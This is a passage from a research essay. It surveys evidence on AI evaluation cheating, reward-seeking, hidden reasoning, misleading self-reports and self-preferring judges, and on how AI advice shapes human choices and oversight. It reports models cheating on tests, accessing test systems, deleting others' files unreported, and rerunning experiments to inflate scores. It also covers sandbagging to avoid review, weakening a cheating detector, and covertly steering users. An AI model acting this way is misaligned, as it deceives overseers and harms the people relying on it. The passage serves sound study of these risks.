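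METR considered this fairly harmless at the time. The model openly described what it was doing, and its programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice. High scores on METR's tests also brought it no reward. METR attributes the cheating to training, where high scores do bring reward, and says the model carried the habit over to similar tasks.

Models released after o3 have also cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. In one test, which a configuration error had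 made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited. They did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It acknowledges that this assurance depends on how good the checks are.

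Cheating can make a measurement unreliable even when it is detected. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task the model could handle, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Counting a cheated task as a success would credit the model with something it had not done, while counting it as a failure might underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

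Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, in 8 percent. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The agent improved its own result by taking something away from other people, so its cheating also narrowed their choices in a small way.

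Low rates are encouraging, but some models may behave better because they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 normally cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. These results are tentative and come from a single task.

### What a model learns from its grader

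Learning to cheat in training can make a model behave worse in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments in which those methods worked. Once the model began to cheat, it also behaved worse on all six of their misalignment tests, which had little to do with coding scores. In a comparison run on the same environments, a penalty kept the model from cheating, and its behaviour on the six tests did not get worse.

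When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated as much as before, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from what the model learned about breaking rules. The experiment gave the model more help with cheating than most training would.

It is hard to tell whether a well-behaved model is doing what its developer wants or what its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training, rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes.

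Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model ignored the grader and followed the leaders, the second copy would break the promise more often.

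Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version therefore sided with the grader far more strongly. The method needed documents that described two authorities with opposite preferences. In preliminary trials, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that did what the grader liked could have been trying to please its users.

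The researchers found a similar trend even for trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or company leaders as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The main change was greater sensitivity to the grader, and the results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leaders, or either against an invented European law.

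Here the model exploits a flawed measure by producing what the grader rewards, without changing the grader. The saved versions came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 would behave. After reading the invented documents, both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than the model had before, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so often. The gap between two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

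In a separate test, the researchers compared an open OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward. A purchasing assistant trained on hundreds of different office tasks could therefore already tend to pursue whatever the council measures when the city starts using it.

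### What the judge gets to see

METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor could not detect. A training accident at Google has since given some idea of how that can happen.

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and people and software can check it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheats that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent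 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose, as a rough guide, that the number of cheats also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 cheats at the start, 89 would have been mentioned in the reasoning. At the end there would have been 126 cheats, with about 80 mentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned cheats would report a fall of about 10 percent, although the total had risen by 26 percent.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Training punished talk about shortcuts, which made it rarer, and anyone who relied on that talk lost part of the evidence. The model could have influenced its judge in this way without planning to hide anything, much as the city's blank forms removed local firms without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives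 the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models also influence judges through the reports they write on their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a method for improving language models after their initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human authors, which neither model had seen.

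Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Correcting for the extra time, and for the parts of its score that came from breaking the task's rules, lowered the figure to 15 percent.

Both models had reported better results than that. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, and their records show that they recognised the effect. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. That score would look like a discovery to a reader who did not know about the other 19 runs.

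The reruns exploited a noisy measure, and the write-ups then influenced the people who had to judge the work. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics. Sol's did not mention them. Both described their methods at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and leave open how much of this was deliberate, confused or incoherent. A reader would have been misled in any of these cases. The city's committee has the same problem when remarks about suppliers are true but leave out what matters.

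Human judges can be misled even when they check a model's work. An automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but peralice skimmed the runs and suspected that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation that comes closer still to the threat model. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Although this was a single incident, it shows a model keeping its result below the level that might have prompted a review, as a sub-threshold act does.

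### AI judges and their own work

Developers often use AI models to grade the output of models, and these judges may favour work like their own even when no one tries to influence them. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge summaries without being told who wrote them. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others about 73 percent of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models favoured it more.

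A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming that have checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were better. The bias did harm mainly when a model had answered incorrectly and still chose its own answer.

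*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also corrects for the difficulty of the questions, because a model that gets a hard question wrong may misjudge any model's answer to it. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 60 percent of the time, and prefers another model's wrong answer to a correct one 55 percent of the time. Only the difference of five percentage points would then be self-preference. After this correction, only about half of the initial findings of self-preference were still statistically significant.

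The correction shows that the models favour their own work less than first measured, but that would not help a city that used a second copy of the assistant to audit the first. If the copy accepts a bad forecast because it would have made the same one, the council is no better off than if the copy had been biased toward its own work. Removing the name from the forecast won't fix this, but a judge that makes different mistakes would help, as would a later check of what the roads actually cost.

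### Who writes the measure

Experiments have produced the least evidence for the route in which a system helps to define its own success. The closest test is part of the study by MacDiarmid's team, in which the researchers asked the model that had learned to cheat to help write a program for detecting cheating and other misbehaviour. In 12 percent of attempts, it tried to weaken the program. A weak detector would affect the score of every model that people later checked with it, while cheating on a task affects only one score.

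Even this experiment was a single short task. Most of the others also concern one task and one score, and the model starts each run with no memory of the last. Epoch AI's project was much longer, but people had fixed its goal and measures beforehand. The city's assistant would have to act in stages over several months. In spring it might suggest defining savings by purchase price alone. In summer it would use that definition in its reports, and by the next budget the council might treat it as settled. None of these experiments tested whether a model would pursue such a plan across separate tasks, or whether people would go along with it.

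An assistant could also redefine success without planning to. If training has taught it to produce whatever scores well, and officials adopt most of the definitions it drafts, each year's definition may suit the assistant a little better than the last, even if it remembers nothing from year to year. Researchers could test for this by giving two agents the same long series of office tasks and letting both propose changes to the targets. Only one agent would have learned in training that its reward depended on those targets. If only that agent's proposals drifted towards easier targets, that would be evidence of capture, whether or not the agent had planned it.

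## Experiments on people who choose with AI advice

An assistant that drafts a slanted shortlist or proposes an easy target has an effect only if people go along with it. Researchers can test this part of the threat model directly by randomly varying the options, their order or their wording and checking whether people's choices change in response.

### Committees and their agendas

The earliest test did not involve AI. In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) draws on this case. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance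 to shape the agenda. They surveyed the members and designed a series of votes to lead to a fleet they liked, and the meeting chose it.

A single meeting proves little, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine also ran committees in a laboratory, where they set members' preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. The committees narrowed the options through a series of votes on which group of options to keep. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

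An invented case shows how grouping the options can change the result. Two of five councillors like the local firm L best, two like the national firm M best, and one likes the national firm N best. The supporters of M and N all rank L second. In head-to-head votes, L would beat M by three to two and N by four to one. But suppose the first vote is "local or national?" and each councillor votes for the group that contains her favourite. L then loses by three to two without being compared with either rival. If the supporter of N realised that M would win the next vote, she would vote "local" because she prefers L to M, and L would win.

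Plott and Levine did not know how widely their result applied. Members of their laboratory committees could hardly talk to one another, so they had little chance to notice that the agenda was being manipulated and organise against it. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), let members talk freely, and the agenda was still the dominant influence.

People may also tolerate a chair who exploits the agenda. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order that the chair chose. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

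### Order and wording

The closest modern equivalent with an AI assistant is a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, which took about 11 minutes. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. About 400 people used each version of the shop.

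| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy measures what share of the books a reader named as promoted were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

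Order alone had little effect. The search engine's figure was close enough to 20 percent that the difference could be chance. The chatbot's figure, 26.8 percent, was above 20 percent but not significantly higher than the search engine's. Wording had a much larger effect, which was similar for all five AI models in the experiment.

The models' most effective tactic seems to have been making the alternatives look worse. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Nearly every sponsored book got glowing praise, so praise did not help explain who chose one. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations. Still, they suggest that the assistant's remark about "two late completions" could matter more than a firm's place on the shortlist.

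Salvi and colleagues also offered each reader a dollar in exchange for the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of these readers therefore accepted the result even after learning how it came about, though little was at stake because the book was cheap.

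### Shorter lists

The same experiment provides less evidence about the effect of leaving options out. The chatbot received five books for each query, while the search engine returned 50, so the chatbot's users were choosing from a shorter list. But a fifth of the books were sponsored in both cases, and the versions also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the results what effect the shorter list had by itself.

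Few trials have tested what happens when an assistant removes options that people would otherwise have seen, although this step is central to the threat model. The formal models don't establish how often people suspect that something is missing and ask for more. A researcher could ask people to describe what they need, remove the best match from half of the shortlists without telling them, and count how many people in each group ask to see the full list. Repeating this with lists of three, ten and 40 names would show whether longer lists make people too confident that nothing is missing.

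In much of the related research, AI agents make the choices instead of people. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shuffled eight products on a mock shopping page and had an AI agent shop there. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used only synthetic data to study how a shopping agent's choice of questions could steer a purchase. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most AI models contacted only a few of the businesses returned by a search, and longer lists led to worse purchases.

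*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's choices with the choices AI agents made for them. The 348 people made more than 10,000 choices from lists of 150 options. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied. Someone who delegated the whole choice to such an agent would still have access to all 150 options but would in practice get the more popular ones.

### Suggestions and hidden goals

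An assistant can influence an opinion without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society, which took about six minutes. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. It suggested ways to continue their sentences, and they could accept or ignore each word.

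The posts moved towards the assistant's side by half a standard deviation, so a typical post written with the assistant favoured that side more than about 69 percent of posts written alone. Opinions moved less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

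Laziness explains only part of the effect. People wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of those who agreed with it. The researchers had made the assistant strongly one-sided, so an ordinary one would probably have less effect.

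*Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that in later studies, opinionated models changed people's minds on a range of social issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier findings that longer suggestions influence opinions more, and that the variety of a model's suggestions affects how similar people's essays become. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help also changes what readers believe a writer thinks, so a councillor could misjudge the views of residents whose letters an AI had polished.

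*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was set up to help. Another secretly earned points for steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same incentive and a list of manipulation tactics.

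For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the second version and 28.3 percent with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent.) For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference, so a hidden goal was enough. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, and in the purchasing scenarios only 13 percent of those who used the second version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The choices were hypothetical, though, so nobody lost money.

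People don't follow AI advice on everything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, another person, or nobody. The preregistered study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave. Most people probably have some idea of how generous they want to be, while hardly anyone has a fixed view on which of 5,495 books to read. A committee that knows little about road builders is more like the book buyers.

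### Can people learn to check?

Psychologists studied automation bias long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer caught 59 percent of the problems it failed to point out, while students without it caught 97 percent. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

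A year later, the same researchers and a colleague tested whether training people about these errors helped. After the training, people followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they still missed problems the computer had not flagged. Pairs did no better than individuals. If this carries over to the city, a warning might make councillors doubt a remark beside a firm's name without helping them notice that another firm is missing, and having five councillors instead of one may not help much.

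In the eBook experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research that treats overreliance as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. Anyone can check a maze solution by tracing the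 path, but a councillor who reads that a firm "answers emails slowly" would have to find the emails to check the claim.

Another approach makes people think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding thinking. A company that markets its assistant as a way to save time has little reason to add a delay that customers dislike.

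### Skills that checking requires

People also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had to use an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The session lasted about an hour and ended with a quiz taken without AI.

Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill someone would most need to supervise an AI that writes code. Programmers who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them.

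Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it do all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the higher scores may be due to the programmers' curiosity rather than their methods.

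Larger experiments found smaller losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. The better controlled of their two fraction experiments had 585 participants and took about 15 minutes. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The AI group also skipped more problems, but the difference was statistically significant only in the other experiment, where the rules for excluding participants may have made the groups unequal.

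*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no such loss, since people understood a piece of code equally well with or without AI help. They reacted 11.2 percent more slowly in a side task when they used AI, a sign of greater mental effort, but they did not report working harder. A committee that asks its staff whether the assistant has made their work easier may therefore get an unreliable answer.

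### From one session to several years

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while the threat model concerns changes over months or years. Suppose each session with a slanted assistant moves someone's opinion by d, and a fraction r of the total shift survives until the next session. After n sessions, the shift is:

> d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If r is below 1, the total shift levels off at d / (1 − r). With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations per session, as in the writing experiment, the total never exceeds 0.4 if half survives each time, but approaches 2 if nine-tenths survives. If nothing fades, it reaches 10 after 50 sessions, which is implausibly large and suggests that something would eventually limit the shift. A one-session experiment measures d but provides almost no information about r.

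To estimate r, researchers have to contact people again. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In their study, 2,190 people each talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they had chosen. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. However, the AI argued openly with evidence, and a shift caused by a few suggested sentences may not last as long.

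The effect of each session can also change as people gain experience. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), using a chatbot made different people's choices more alike, and this effect did not change noticeably over ten tasks. However, ten tasks in one experiment give people much less experience than a year of use at work. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could build trust or make people more sceptical.

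Skill loss may last beyond the first session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without it. The AI group finished faster (16.4 minutes versus 24.1) but scored lower on two later quizzes. From the first quiz to the second, the share who could not recall a single line of their code rose from 24 to 41 percent in the AI group and stayed at 4 percent in the other. This is a lasting effect of one session and doesn't show the effects of daily use. Clinics where doctors have worked with AI for months can provide better evidence of those.

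Some effects add up even if they don't change how anyone thinks afterwards. If being first on the list raised a firm's chance of winning from 20 to 26.8 percent, as it did for books in the chatbot, the firm would win about 14 extra contracts out of 200, even though each committee meeting started afresh. A firm that leaves the register also stays off it until somebody puts it back. A short experiment can be quite informative about these parts of the threat model, if its participants are more like councillors than like online volunteers choosing an eBook.

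### Advice that adds options

AI advice can also draw attention to possibilities that people had missed. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the helpful assistant led people to switch to the best purchase in 31.7 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for the version with a hidden goal. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people moved towards considerations that the chatbot raised, and their choices converged. Some of that convergence was on correct answers, as people became more accurate on tasks that had one.

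An assistant can widen one person's options while narrowing a group's. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Likewise, if every department in a city used the same assistant, each might consider a firm it hadn't known about, but they might all consider the same one.

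Evidence from the board game Go covers a longer period but does not come from a randomised experiment. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman AI can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best humans in 2016, the players' moves became better and more original. Professionals study with these programs but must play official games without them, so they still practise making decisions themselves. They also find out quickly whether a new idea works, by winning or losing.

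## Records from AI systems in use

Professional Go players leave a public record of every move, but most records of other people's AI use are visible only to a company or an employer. Researchers have begun to analyse some of these records, which cover real decisions, sometimes over months. The records are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments on reliance, because nobody randomly assigned the people in them to use AI.

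### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person believes false things about the world, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise would not. Or, if she is short of time, she could ask it to write her public comment and send one that misstates her position.

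A transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations in which such a loss could happen. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that the conversation could lead the user to believe something false. In severe cases, the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. In severe cases, the user does so systematically.
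- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In severe cases, this covers many areas of life.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

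Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. In the relationship conversations, the chatbot called people's partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" and wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for this and seldom objected.

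One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest. On a test set, over 95 percent of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a loose standard, since a grader that called every moderate case severe would meet it. The filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures are therefore good for telling a rate of one in a thousand from one in ten, but less good for comparing 0.07 percent with 0.08 percent. A Claude model grading conversations with Claude may also overlook mistakes that Claude tends to make.

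### Potential and actual loss

Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to explain the word "potential". A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This control gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a chatbot that writes someone's break-up message has the potential to disempower them, but the message may be exactly what they wanted.

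The researchers also looked for signs that a loss had actually occurred. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (about 270). Some users had come to believe in conspiracies against them and had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Most of these users expressed no regret. Others had sent messages the chatbot wrote and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in this sample. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

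A bigger limitation for the threat model is that the researchers, to protect privacy, did not link conversations by the same person. Suppose a man asks the chatbot about one difficult message in January and by June asks it before every message he sends. Each conversation might rate only as "mild", below the threshold for the main results, although he has handed the chatbot many of the decisions in his private life.

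The published rates also don't measure how many people are at risk, because they are consistent with very different shares of users being affected. If someone has 500 conversations a year, and each has an independent 0.076 percent chance of severe reality distortion potential, the chance of at least one such conversation is about 32 percent. But if a small group of users accounts for nearly all such conversations, the share of people affected could be below 1 percent.

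The study also doesn't measure foreclosure. Sharma and colleagues leave the narrowing of people's options to future work, and by their definition a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered, however few options he has. They count a lost skill only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it, or act on their values, so they wouldn't count forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device. It isn't clear whether they would count a clerk forgetting how to vet a supplier.

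### A rising trend and a flattering measure

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in a different set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent.

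The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on release, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot.

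The kind of person who leaves a rating may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have some disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints that the model failed at a simple task. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to about 7 percent, even though the number stays at 50.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, on all three scales. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs of actual reality distortion. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of actual action or value judgement distortion, and in many of those the user had expressed regret. Users therefore seem to mark a loss with a thumbs-down mainly when they have noticed it. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would be relying on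 the judgement of users whom the chatbot had already influenced, which is metric capture.

It is less clear how far this happens in practice. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick among them. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. So this preference model did not push Claude towards such answers as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

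### Who still approves each step

Sharma's team studied people who asked for advice. Records of agents, which act for their users, show more directly how much people delegate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent.

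Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, noting that experienced users don't step in much more often.

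Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more correction even if they watched no more closely. People who never trusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained. Neither figure measures whether users step in at the right moment, though programmers can at least run the code to see if it works.

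The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. Such pauses are a form of oversight, as Anthropic says, but they also give the agent control over the agenda because it decides which approaches to offer. The study did not examine which approaches the agent left out.

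Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It judged only 0.8 percent of them irreversible, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The figure for human involvement was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. These human involvement figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none. Since Anthropic could not link the actions into sequences, the 0.8 percent figure is weak evidence about whether human choices narrow gradually.

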